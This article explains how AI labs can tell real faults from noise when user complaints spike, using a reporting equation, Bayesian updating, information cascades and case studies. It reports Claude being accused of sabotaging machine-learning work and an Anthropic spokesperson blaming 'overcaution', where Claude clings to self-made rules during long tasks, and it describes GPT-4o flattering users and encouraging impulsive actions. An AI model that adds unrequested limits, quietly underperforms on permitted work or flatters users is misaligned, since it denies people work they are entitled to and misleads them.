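# Telling real information from noise when user reports about an AI model spike

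## What are crowd-sourced safety signals, and why can a sudden rise mislead?

A crowd-sourced safety signal is a pattern in reports from people outside an AI lab that may point to a fault or harm in one of the lab's models. Labs test models before release, but the public uses them in far more ways than any test covers, and some faults are discovered only because users complain. A spike is a rise in reports well above the usual level within hours, days or weeks. It may mean the model has become worse, but it can also happen because more people are using the model, a complaint has gone viral, or users have read about a fault in the news and started looking for it.

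Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced a spike in user complaints in late November 2026. On 24 November Pietro Schirano, a startup founder and former Anthropic contractor, wrote on X that Claude models used for machine-learning research would "try to sabotage the work at every stage". *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) describes a Reddit thread in which many users reported the same experience, and a dating-app founder who accused Claude of quietly ignoring the skin-tone preferences he wanted his product to apply. More users joined in on 27 November, according to *Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026), and a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News passed 600 points.

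Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work. He attributed some of the reports to "overcaution", in which Claude clings to rules it has made for itself during long tasks. A Chinese news summary, 凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), reports that he also said the same behaviour appears in models without the training changes that users suspected. Users had grounds for suspicion, because Anthropic had deliberately limited some AI research skills in its Fable 5.2 model. It had also used hidden safeguards to weaken Fable 5's help with some AI research for the first two days after that model's launch in June, and later apologised. The lab therefore had to work out whether the model had changed or only what people were saying about it.

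### Where the reports come from

The most useful reports for engineers tend to come through the product itself, from a thumbs-down button or a typed command, because the user can send the conversation along with the complaint. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), Anthropic credits people who used the /feedback command or posted reproducible examples online with making it possible to find three faults in its programming tool. This channel misses users who close the window without reporting a problem, and the lab can't freely inspect their sessions either. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic account saying that the company's privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly ones that users have not submitted as feedback.

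Support tickets come mostly from customers who want a refund, restored access or help meeting a deadline. They are good for detecting outages and billing faults, but they tend to miss people harmed by someone else's use of a model, who rarely have an account to complain from.

Developers and heavy users dominate the social media channel, at least in the Claude episodes. People can post without sharing a transcript, and the lab often cannot match a post to a session, model version or setting. Some of these posts are still valuable. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) rank publicly shared transcripts among the three best outside sources for detecting AI systems that slip out of human control, and cite an observatory at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that has documented hundreds of incidents this way. They also concede that outsiders cannot see many of the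 most diagnostic records, such as internal logs.

Bug bounties pay outsiders for demonstrating a flaw, and in red-team exercises people attack a model on purpose. Both draw specialists, whose submissions usually include proof. But specialists search where the rules and payments direct them, so the number of submissions about a flaw is a poor measure of how often ordinary users encounter it.

Incident databases serve researchers and policymakers more than engineers. AI companies don't have to report incidents to the AI Incident Database, unlike American aviation companies, which must report accidents by law. The database therefore holds incidents that became notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover, and its editors ask readers to treat the collection as representative only of "public incidents".

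The one advantage of opinion polls over every other channel is that they also count satisfied users. When the website Android Authority asked its readers whether Google's Gemini had become worse in recent months, more than 1,200 voted. Walker (2026), in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*, reports that over 60% answered yes, just under 20% answered no and 14.6% were unsure. However, the site ran the poll because Reddit users were already calling Gemini "dumber", and readers chose whether to vote. Nobody tested the model, so the result measures opinion among interested people after a rumour had started.

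The same event can be reported through several of these channels. For example, a user might press thumbs-down and then post a screenshot, a journalist might write about it, and a database editor might file the article. Unless someone merges the four records (deduplication), the same fault is counted four times.

### What a count of reports is made of

The number of reports in a given period breaks down into six quantities:

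**N = E × (f × d + a) × q × k**

Here N is the number of reports, and E is exposure, the amount of use, such as the number of sessions. The rate of true faults per session is f, and d is the share of those faults that users notice. The rate of false alarms per session is a, where a false alarm is a case in which a user believes something is wrong although the model has no fault. The sum in brackets is therefore the rate per session at which people think they have seen a problem. A fraction q of them report it, and each reported event produces k reports on average, including reposts and duplicates.

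The equation is true by definition as long as q and k are averages over all the events, so it predicts nothing by itself. It is useful because it shows how little we can learn from N about f, the only term that describes the model's faults.

Suppose a model handles 10 million sessions a day (all figures here are invented). One session in 1,000 contains a true fault, and users notice a fifth of those, which makes 2 noticed faults per 10,000 sessions. False alarms add 3 per 10,000, for a total of 5,000 perceived problems a day. If 2% of them lead to a report and each report appears twice, the lab receives 200 reports a day. Any one of the following changes would raise that to 400.

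| Term | Before | After | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (E) | 10 million sessions | 20 million sessions | New customers |
| True faults (f) | 1 per 1,000 sessions | 3.5 per 1,000 sessions | A botched update |
| Share noticed (d) | 20% | 70% | A news story describing the symptom |
| False alarms (a) | 3 per 10,000 sessions | 8 per 10,000 sessions | Users blaming the model for their own errors |
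| Chance of reporting (q) | 2% | 4% | A more prominent feedback button |
| Copies per event (k) | 2 | 4 | A viral post |

The fault rate has to rise to 3.5 times its original level to double the count, because most of the perceived problems were already false alarms. If faults merely doubled, the lab would see 280 reports a day, which it might well attribute to a busy week. Several small increases can also combine to produce a spike. If exposure, willingness to report and copying each grow by 26%, the count doubles even though the model has not changed.

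A real increase in faults can also go unnoticed. Suppose faults rise by 40%, but users grow tired of complaining and the chance of reporting falls from 2% to 1.4%. The lab then receives 196 reports a day, slightly fewer than before.

A lab can correct for exposure by dividing reports by sessions, which it can count from its own logs, but outsiders usually can't. When complaints about Claude rose in April 2026, Fortune (2026) noted on 14 April that Anthropic was also trying to serve its "newest wave of customers", so some of the rise could have come from growth alone. Dividing by sessions doesn't correct for the other terms, which tend to rise and fall together. A widely read story about a fault makes users more likely to notice the fault, imagine it, report it and repost other people's accounts of it.

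Some degradations produce almost no reports because d is close to zero. The hidden June safeguards are an extreme case. Fable 5's system card, the document in which Anthropic describes the model's tests and safeguards, stated that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". An affected user would have seen a mediocre answer and perhaps blamed the prompt.

### Informed reports and noise reports

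An informed report is based on the reporter's own observation of the model, so it adds evidence. A noise report is one the lab would have received whether or not the model had a new fault. The sender may still be sincere, and may even turn out to be right.

In the November wave, Arbus complained that people were sharing screenshots of the old Fable 5 system card. The screenshots were genuine and had been news in June, but they were noise as evidence about the model in November, because anyone could post them regardless of how the current model behaved.

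Many reports mix observation with explanation. Cornelißen describes a developer, Astropulse, who wrote that he was sceptical of the sabotage claims and so tested them on his own project. He compared a model that Claude had looked after for 24,000 training steps with one that Gemini Neon had trained for only 4,000. The comparison is an observation and belongs in the evidence, but he made it because of the thread and took his explanation from there. One comparison on one project cannot distinguish sabotage from ordinary bad engineering.

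Noise is harder to spot when a complaint includes numbers. During the April 2026 complaints, users circulated a result from a testing platform, BridgeBench, in which Claude's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 68.3%. TechDefused reports that an outside researcher, Paul Calcraft, objected that the two runs had used different sets of tasks and that scores on the comparable tasks had moved only modestly. Only that modest shift was real information about the model, and the large drop that people shared could have appeared with no change in the model. VentureBeat observed at the time that benchmark claims tend to spread farther than a remark that a model "feels worse", so how far a complaint spreads depends on how it looks as well as on whether it is sound. Anthropic found real faults in its programming tool later that month, which shows that a weak report can coincide with a real fault.

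### How far a report should move a belief

The standard tool for weighing a report is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the fault exists divided by its probability if the fault doesn't exist. Multiplying the prior odds of a fault by this ratio gives the updated odds.

Suppose a lab starts with a 10% probability that this week's update broke something. A user then reports a symptom that is six times as likely when there is a fault, appearing in 60% of weeks with a broken update and 10% of weeks without one. Out of 100 weeks, 10 have a broken update, and the symptom appears in 6 of them. It also appears in 9 of the 90 weeks without a fault. Six of the 15 weeks with the symptom therefore have a real fault, so the report raises the probability from 10% to 40%.

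A second user who independently meets the same symptom raises the probability to 80%, and a third raises it to 96%. Fifty copies of the first post leave it at 40%, because people will repost it about as readily whether or not the fault is real, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of about one. An analyst who treated the fifty as independent would multiply the odds by six fifty times and arrive at near certainty from a single observation. People may even rationally set aside what they have seen for themselves and follow earlier posters, which economists call an information cascade.

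Other evidence has a ratio near one for less obvious reasons. Several of Claude's accusers cited its admissions of a "mistake" when they confronted it. According to 凤凰网, Drew Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd, replied that questioning a model proves nothing, because models nearly always apologise even when they made the right choice. If a model apologises either way, its apology does not help distinguish sabotage from an honest error.

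The large number of sessions also makes reports harder to interpret. Suppose a symptom leads to one report per million sessions when the model is sound and six per million when it is faulty. With 10 million sessions a day, the lab should expect about 10 reports a day from a sound model and 60 from a faulty one. It is almost sure to receive at least one either way, so receiving a report is almost no evidence of a fault. A fault makes a report six times as likely only for a session that somebody picked before knowing how it went. A rise from 10 reports to 60 would be very strong evidence of a fault, but only if the reports were independent and the other terms of the identity had not changed.

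The conclusion also depends on the prior. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison (2025) remarked that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded, though he was writing about an exception, a faulty upgrade that degraded Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry in its public incident log, records more exceptions within weeks. That history supports a low but nonzero prior, and people can disagree in good faith about its value. A researcher who remembered the hidden safeguards of June might have started at 30% in November, and the same sixfold evidence would have raised that to 72%.

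### The two errors

When a lab dismisses reports of a real fault, the fault continues to affect users. In spring 2026 Anthropic found early reports about its programming tool "challenging to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback", and its own tests did not at first reproduce the problem. One harmful change stayed in place from 4 March to 7 April. Some users cancelled their subscriptions, and Fortune (2026) reported on 24 April that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response. A lab also loses information when customers leave, because they stop sending reports.

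Good internal numbers can make a lab more likely to make this error. In May 2025, OpenAI explained why it had released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. It wrote that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that the small group who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these reports, which were informed but few and vague.

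Searching for a fault that doesn't exist takes up engineers' time, and it may reduce users' privacy if it involves reading their conversations. The lab may also withdraw a helpful update. It is hard to know when to stop searching, because finding nothing after a week doesn't rule out a fault. Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the cause of one real bug because two unrelated experiments were masking it.

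Whether to investigate depends on the probability of a fault and the losses from each possible error. Let M be the loss from missing a real fault, C the loss from a pointless investigation and p the probability of a fault. Investigating is better when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p exceeds C / (C + M). If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%, so the 40% from the earlier example would not justify a full investigation. If missing the fault would be nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%. A lab can probably wait for a second independent report before investigating a complaint about long-winded answers, but it should immediately start checking a report that a model has given someone dangerous medical advice, even if the report offers little evidence.

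## What did recent waves of complaints about AI models turn out to be?

To apply such a threshold, a lab needs some idea of how often users have been right in past waves of complaints. Since spring 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have explained several of these waves in postmortems, engineers' public accounts of what failed and why. In the three best-documented waves, users had noticed something real but were often wrong about the reason. Other waves have only a partial explanation, or none.

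### Claude, August to September 2025

Some users began to report worse answers from Claude in early August 2025. By late August, developers were sharing examples on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Many complained about declining code quality, and some posted broken or contradictory outputs. They speculated that Anthropic was throttling results or had quietly changed its models. Customers also had other reasons to be annoyed. The service had capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August, according to Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*.

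Anthropic admitted in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) that its benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics did not capture the decline users described. The early complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its engineers eventually found three separate bugs, which overlapped for about a week.

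| Fault | When it was active | What users could see | Where it struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September, with the last platforms fixed by 18 September | Weaker answers, often for a whole conversation | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour of 31 August |
| Misconfigured servers corrupted the output | 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September |
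| A compiler error discarded likely words | From 25–26 August until 4 September (Haiku 3.5) or 12 September (Opus 3) | Erratic answers that differed between identical attempts | Haiku 3.5, and probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests |

The routing bug explains why the complaints jumped when they did. Anthropic had set up some servers for an upcoming feature that would let Sonnet 4 read up to a million tokens (words and word fragments) at once. From 5 August, a few ordinary requests went to those servers by mistake. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how the system spread requests across servers, and the share of misdirected requests began to climb, eventually reaching twenty times its original level. Negative reports spiked the same day. Nobody connected the two at first, because Anthropic had no clear way to link online complaints to recent infrastructure changes. Searching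 for a fault in the model itself on 29 August would have found nothing, since the bug was already 24 days old and the change that spread it looked harmless.

The fault also affected some users much more than the average share suggests. Routing was "sticky", so once a request had reached a wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misdirected. The bug rarely affected customers who reached Claude through other companies. At the bug's peak, it affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service, and on Google's Vertex AI it affected fewer than four in a million. A developer on Vertex could therefore accurately report no problems on the same afternoon that a Claude Code user kept getting bad answers.

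The compiler error produced complaints that were even harder to check. To write each token, Claude draws from a list of the most probable candidates. Some steps of that calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could give different results for which candidate was most probable, and the best one was sometimes missing from the list. In December 2024 engineers had added a workaround for a related symptom. They removed it on 26 August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the root cause, which exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut that the chips used to find the top candidates. Whether the bug appeared depended on details such as how many requests a chip was processing together and whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, so an engineer who tried a user's prompt and got a good answer had learned very little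 about whether the complaint was true.

Anthropic gave several reasons why its evaluations missed these problems. Willison quotes its remark that "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes", so a test that scores only the final answer can miss an error along the way. The evaluations also did not run continuously on the production system, where the routing bug was. Even with a test on that system, the bug would have been hard to detect in early August. If the test had sent 1,000 questions and the bug had ruined half of the answers it affected, only four answers would have changed, too few to notice without a much larger test.

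Anthropic announced two of the bugs in its public incident log on 9 September and added that it was still looking into complaints about Opus 4.1. On 12 September, 38 days after the first bug appeared, it wrote that it had identified the root causes. The Decoder concluded that users had been right. The answers had become worse, but the postmortem does not support the theory of deliberate throttling. Anthropic wrote that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders cannot verify that statement, though the three bugs fit the dates and symptoms well. The evidence is weakest for the compiler error in Sonnet 4, because engineers never reproduced it there and undid the change only as a precaution.

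### Claude Code, March to April 2026

Six months later, Anthropic faced a longer wave of complaints about Claude Code. Users first said the tool felt less intelligent. Later they said it was forgetful and repetitive and made odd choices about what to do next, and some said they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. In its April 2026 postmortem, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model.

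One of the changes was deliberate. In February, Anthropic had set Claude Code to use high "reasoning effort" by default with its new model Opus 4.6, so that the model worked through a problem at length before acting. Some users found that it thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests suggested that medium effort would be slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, so on 4 March it made medium the default and explained the change in a message inside the tool. After users complained, it added startup notices and an effort selector to show them how to switch back, but most users stayed on the default. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April. Users were right that they had been getting less, even though the software was working as designed.

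A bug caused the forgetfulness. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made each edit. To avoid processing the whole conversation again at every step, Anthropic keeps recent text in a temporary store, the cache, which it clears after a period of inactivity. Resuming an old session therefore means processing the whole conversation again. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team described a user who returned after an hour to a session of 900,000 tokens and used a large part of a usage allowance on the next message (InfoQ, 2026). On 26 March, Anthropic tried to reduce this usage by deleting old reasoning once whenever someone resumed a session after more than an hour. A coding mistake made the deletion repeat at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach.

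The repeated deletions also meant that the stored text no longer matched the conversation, so the system had to process more of the conversation again. Anthropic believes this used up people's allowances. The complaints about memory and usage limits, which had seemed unrelated, therefore probably had the same cause. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

The third change was in place for four days. Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tended to write at length, so Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before the user's request. The instruction limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final reply unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3%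 drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March. They were hard to tell from normal variation because each change affected a different group of users at a different time, so the combined effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. The company quickly and correctly confirmed that its API, which developers use to connect their own software to the model, was working properly, but this did not rule out a fault in Claude Code itself. Many employees were also using a different build of the tool from the public one. The deletion bug passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had sat idle. An unrelated change in how the tool displayed reasoning then suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even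 when they tested public builds.

The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD. In early April she posted an audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which the tool saves on a user's own computer. She found that the number of files Claude read for each file it edited had fallen from 6.6 to 2.0. A programmer who edits code without first reading the code around it is more likely to break something, so the ratio offered a way to measure whether Claude had become careless, as users complained. It also let her compare Claude's earlier and later behaviour by the same measure, which a user relying on memory can't do.

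Laurenzo's audit was strong evidence that Claude had behaved differently for her team, but much weaker evidence of the cause. She linked the decline to a change that hid the model's reasoning, although Cherny replied that this affected only what users saw on screen. She also blamed updates from February, but the earliest change in Anthropic's postmortem dates from 4 March. The audit covered one team's work, and harder or different tasks could also have changed the ratio.

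Anthropic published its full account on 23 April, about seven weeks after the first complaints. Before that, the company had implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, according to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026).

The postmortem does not confirm every complaint in the wave. Anthropic had fixed the deletion bug by 10 April and did not add the word limits until 16 April, so none of the three changes was active in between. Yet Fortune reported on the complaints on 14 April. Some users may have been describing the previous weeks, still running the uncorrected version, or repeating what they had read. Anthropic may also have missed another fault.

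### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that it flattered them. They posted conversations in which the model praised absurd business ideas or applauded someone for giving up medication. OpenAI later wrote that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

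Before the release, OpenAI ran A/B tests, in which a company gives the new version to a random sample of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. The small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had doubts, but they had no score to set against these results, because none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured flattery.

OpenAI's explanation of the cause shows why the ratings were a poor guide. The update had added a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that this signal had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery, and that several other changes had contributed, though each had looked beneficial alone. The company had trained the model partly to win users' approval and then treated their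 approval as evidence that the training had worked. The number of thumbs-down reports might even have fallen as the flattery grew worse.

Within days, by Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The case was easier than the Claude ones because anyone could recognise the fault in a single screenshot and try to reproduce it, and the update had gone to ChatGPT users in general. OpenAI also had an obvious recent change to undo, so it could remove the update before working out the exact cause.

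### Waves with a partial explanation or none

In autumn 2025 OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its programming tool, and found no single large fault. The complaints had increased around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) explains that neither the team's own use of Codex nor its main product metrics showed a problem. OpenAI nevertheless assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full time. It moved its own staff to the same setup as customers and improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that produced it. The engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day, while a separate group spent a working week proposing possible causes and testing them one at a time.

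The engineers found several small problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so they removed it. A bug in the way Codex selected tokens could make it switch languages in the middle of a sentence, for example from English to Korean, but this affected less than 0.25% of sessions. They ruled out other possible causes, including recent changes to the prompts, the web search option and two stray line breaks in the text that the model received.

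Some of the decline seems to have come from how people used Codex. When a conversation grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. Tests confirmed that performance fell with each compaction in a session, and a growing share of sessions included one. Users were also connecting more outside tools to Codex, and simpler setups did better in OpenAI's tests. A user could therefore have got worse results in October than in September from an unchanged model. That user's report would have described a real problem rather than noise, but withdrawing the latest model would not have fixed it.

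Users also complained that tasks were taking longer, although OpenAI's monitoring showed that response times had improved. In a few of the submitted sessions, engineers saw the model retrying a step and allowing itself more time with each attempt. These retries could slow down the whole task even if each response was quick, so both the complaints and the monitoring data could be accurate.

Another wave of complaints came in September 2026, within days of OpenAI launching its flagship model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI did find faults, although this wave is sometimes treated as unexplained. 财闻's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026) reports a 12 September statement by Tibo, the head of Codex, listing three problems his team had fixed after working with some of the users who complained. "Skills" (reusable instructions) written for older models were activating too often and could stop Astra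 from checking its work. An optional experiment in managing long conversations, which had reached roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users, could make Astra stop early or answer an old message. Some misconfigured servers had also measurably lowered quality for a small part of the traffic.

Three days later, 快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), an article the Chinese technology outlet posted on a news platform, described users who found that a new software build had eased the decline but not ended it. Based on forum posts, the outlet thought that Chinese-speaking users had suffered most and that OpenAI had sent many of them to a weaker model. It offered no measurements, but it recommended a web page that is supposed to identify a GPT model from the "random" numbers it produces, on the theory that each model picks them in a characteristic way. If the method works, many users could test the rerouting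 claim together. It still wouldn't show whether the real Astra had become worse, because it tests which model is responding, not how well that model works.

The programmer Armin Ronacher made a more informative complaint. He let a group of AI agents organise their own work on a modified version of the Python programming language, and after 35 hours and about four billion tokens they had produced nothing of value. In the records, he found behaviour he had not seen from OpenAI's earlier models, and he then met the same problems in ordinary programming with Astra. His report is based on his own observation and describes the conditions in detail, but it compares Astra with older models. It is therefore evidence that Astra behaves differently from them, not that Astra declined after its launch. People who complain that a new model has "got worse" often don't make clear which they mean.

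OpenAI has not said how much of the Astra wave its three repairs explain. It gave a number of users for only one of them, and how many people complained is unknown. The wave is best described as partly explained, with some confirmed faults.

Even less evidence supports the Gemini complaints of October and November 2026. *Wait, is Google Gemini really getting 'dumber'?* (Walker, 2026) describes complaints about misunderstood questions, worse images and answers from the expensive Pro model that had become as brief as those from the cheaper Flash. Users in one thread dated the decline to a recent update that introduced low, medium and high thinking levels. Google had also just announced new limits for people on its free and cheapest plans. Either change could have given some users a weaker service without any fault in the models, much as the lower effort setting did in Claude Code.

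However, the complaints do not all date the decline to the same time. Some of the Reddit criticism went back to June, and one commenter on the later poll had last thought Gemini good in December 2025. Another believed that the decline affected every subscription tier, which the new limits on budget plans would not explain. Walker also complained about Gemini as an assistant in the car, but wrote that it had been terrible ever since it replaced the older Google Assistant. In a separate reader poll with 909 votes, 46% wanted the Assistant back. Long-standing dislike like this can fill a thread about a recent decline, but it is not evidence that Gemini recently got worse.

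Android Authority's later poll can't show whether Gemini got worse, because its readers chose whether to take part. Walker puts the share who thought it had at just under 65% after leaving out people who don't use Gemini, but this doesn't correct for the possibility that dissatisfied users were more likely to vote. Neither article includes a statement from Google or a test of the same tasks on an earlier and a later version. The complaints are therefore unexplained, though they may still be accurate. The Claude Code complaints would be similarly unexplained today if Anthropic had stopped investigating them at the end of March 2026.

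Measurements alone do not always settle such a dispute. In 2023, when many users thought GPT-4 had become worse, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared its March and June versions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* The first version of their study found that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran as written had fallen from 52% to 10%.

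Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that these results showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. Every number in the test was prime. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime", so neither was testing whether the numbers were prime, and only the default guess had changed. In the programming test, the June version had put formatting marks around its code, which made an automatic check fail even if the code itself was correct. The distinction matters to a lab because the two problems need different repairs, but a formatting change may break users' software just as badly as a loss of capability.

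### What the confirmed waves had in common

The confirmed faults usually left at least one symptom that ordinary disappointment would not explain. Thai characters in an English answer suggest a problem with how the model selects tokens, and a reply to an old message suggests a problem with how the system handles the conversation. Engineers can search logs for such symptoms. In the OpenAI forum thread *Perceived Drop in GPT-5 Quality Over the Last Few Weeks*, the original poster described ignored instructions, lost context and reasoning that lasted only two or three seconds. Other participants had to ask which GPT-5 model this was and whether the documentation in the user's projects had recently grown. Without those answers, nobody could connect the complaint to a particular change.

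A vague complaint is hard to use, but it can still be correct. When a user's Claude Code moved from high to medium effort, "less intelligent" was about the best description they could give.

Records helped in nearly every confirmed case. Anthropic credited detailed user reports in both of its waves, and the Codex team traced submitted conversations through its systems. It is harder to say how strongly a record suggests that a fault exists, because records also help engineers find faults. Some real faults in the unexplained waves may have been missed because nobody sent in a usable session.

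Contradictory reports were a poor reason to dismiss a wave of complaints. In both Claude episodes, people disagreed about the symptoms because several faults were affecting different models or groups of users at once. The reports looked random when mixed together, but at least some would have formed patterns if sorted by model, platform, software version and date.

Users suspected deliberate throttling in the Claude wave of 2025, which had other causes, and again in the Astra and Gemini waves. This suspicion seems to appear whether or not there is a fault, so it is very weak evidence of one. A recent change by the lab is also weak evidence. The Codex team removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on and off, planned to remove 80 more, and reviewed over 100 past code changes in one component. With so many changes, some change will come shortly before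 almost any wave, so the timing is persuasive only if the change could also have produced the symptom in the users who reported it.

The same caution applies to bugs that a lab finds during an investigation. Complex software always contains some bugs, so a lab that searches hard will usually find a few even if the complaints were baseless. A bug explains a wave of complaints only if its dates, size and symptoms fit. The Codex language bug fitted the reports of sentences that changed language, but it affected under 0.25% of sessions, too few to explain a general decline.

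Published postmortems also make complaint waves look more likely to reflect real faults than they are. Labs have more reason to publish when they find a serious fault, because they need to explain it and win back customers. If they find nothing, they have little to write about, and announcing it would annoy the people who complained. As an invented example, suppose that 20 of 100 waves come from real faults, and that labs publish postmortems for 16 of those and for only 4 of the other 80. Then 80% of the postmortems would describe a real fault, although only 20% of the waves had one.

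Labs rarely publish an investigation that found no large fault. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* is an exception, though even that inquiry found several small ones. A fault that a lab can identify within two days is also much more likely to be recorded than a slow decline that nobody can explain. In May 2026, for example, the head of Codex acknowledged two bugs that had degraded GPT-5.5 over the previous 48 hours and declared them fixed the next day, according to Editor J in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*. The published cases show that users can detect faults that a lab's own tests miss, but a lab can't use them to estimate how likely the next wave of complaints is to reflect a real fault. For that, it would need a record of every wave it investigated, including those in which it found nothing.

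## How can many reports amount to little evidence?

Without a reliable base rate, a lab has to rely more on the reports themselves. Fifty reposts of one complaint add no evidence beyond the original. Fifty complaints are harder to judge when each person wrote their own after reading the earlier ones. Even if all fifty people are honest and sensible, the last forty-eight complaints can add no evidence. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) show how this can happen even when everyone reasons correctly.

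### How a sensible crowd settles on the wrong answer

In Banerjee's example, a hundred people choose one at a time between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. People can see where earlier diners went but not what tips those diners had.

Suppose 99 of the tips favour B, but the one person with a tip for A arrives first and goes to A. The second person has a tip for B and can infer that the first had one for A. The two tips cancel out, so the second person relies on the 51% and also chooses A. The third person learns nothing from the second's choice, because the second would have chosen A with either tip. The third is therefore in the same position as the second and also chooses A. All 100 people end up at A, although their combined tips would have made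 it practically certain that B was better.

Bikhchandani and colleagues start from even odds, which makes their version easier to apply to complaints. Suppose a lab has updated an AI model, and there is a 50% chance that the update made it worse. Each user has had one session, which gives the right impression two times in three. Users then post, one after another, that the model is "worse" or "fine". They can read the earlier verdicts but can't see the sessions behind them.

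The first user has only their own session to go on, so they post what they saw. If the second user saw the same thing, they post the same report. If they saw the opposite, the two experiences cancel out, and we can assume that the second user goes with their own. Readers can therefore tell from the first two posts what both users saw.

If the first two posts disagree, they cancel out, and the third user has only their own session to go on, as the first user did. But if both posts say "worse", they outweigh one good session, so the third user posts "worse" whatever happened in their own. The fourth user can work this out and learns nothing from the third post. That leaves the fourth user with the same two informative posts, so they make the same choice, as does everyone after them, in what is called an information cascade.

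Suppose the update was harmless. The probability that the first two users both get the right impression is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the probability that both get the wrong one is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases they disagree, and the process starts again with the next pair. Right cascades are therefore four times as common as wrong ones, and one crowd in five settles on the wrong answer. Fewer than 2% of crowds are still undecided after ten posts, and another thousand users after that make no difference. If 101 users had posted their own impressions without looking at anyone else's, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand.

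Someone who reads 500 posts of "worse" in such a thread should be 80% sure that the update made the model worse, the same as if they had read only the first two posts.

The risk of a wrong cascade depends on how reliable one session is and on what people do when the evidence is tied. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, give a formula that covers both. If q is the probability that a private impression is right, and β is the share of people who follow their own impression in a tie, the probability of a wrong cascade is:

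**(1 − q)(1 − βq) / (1 − 2βq(1 − q))**

Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed that people toss a coin when the evidence is tied, so β is one half. The second user may then repeat the first post despite having seen the opposite, which makes wrong cascades more common.

| A private impression is right | Wrong cascades if people follow their own impression in a tie | Wrong cascades if they toss a coin |
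|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 31% | 37% |
| 67% of the time | 20% | 29% |
| 75% of the time | 10% | 19% |
| 90% of the time | 1% | 6% |

A complaint that a model feels "less intelligent" probably belongs near the top of this table, because one session is poor evidence of a drop in intelligence, while a report of Thai characters in an English answer belongs near the bottom.

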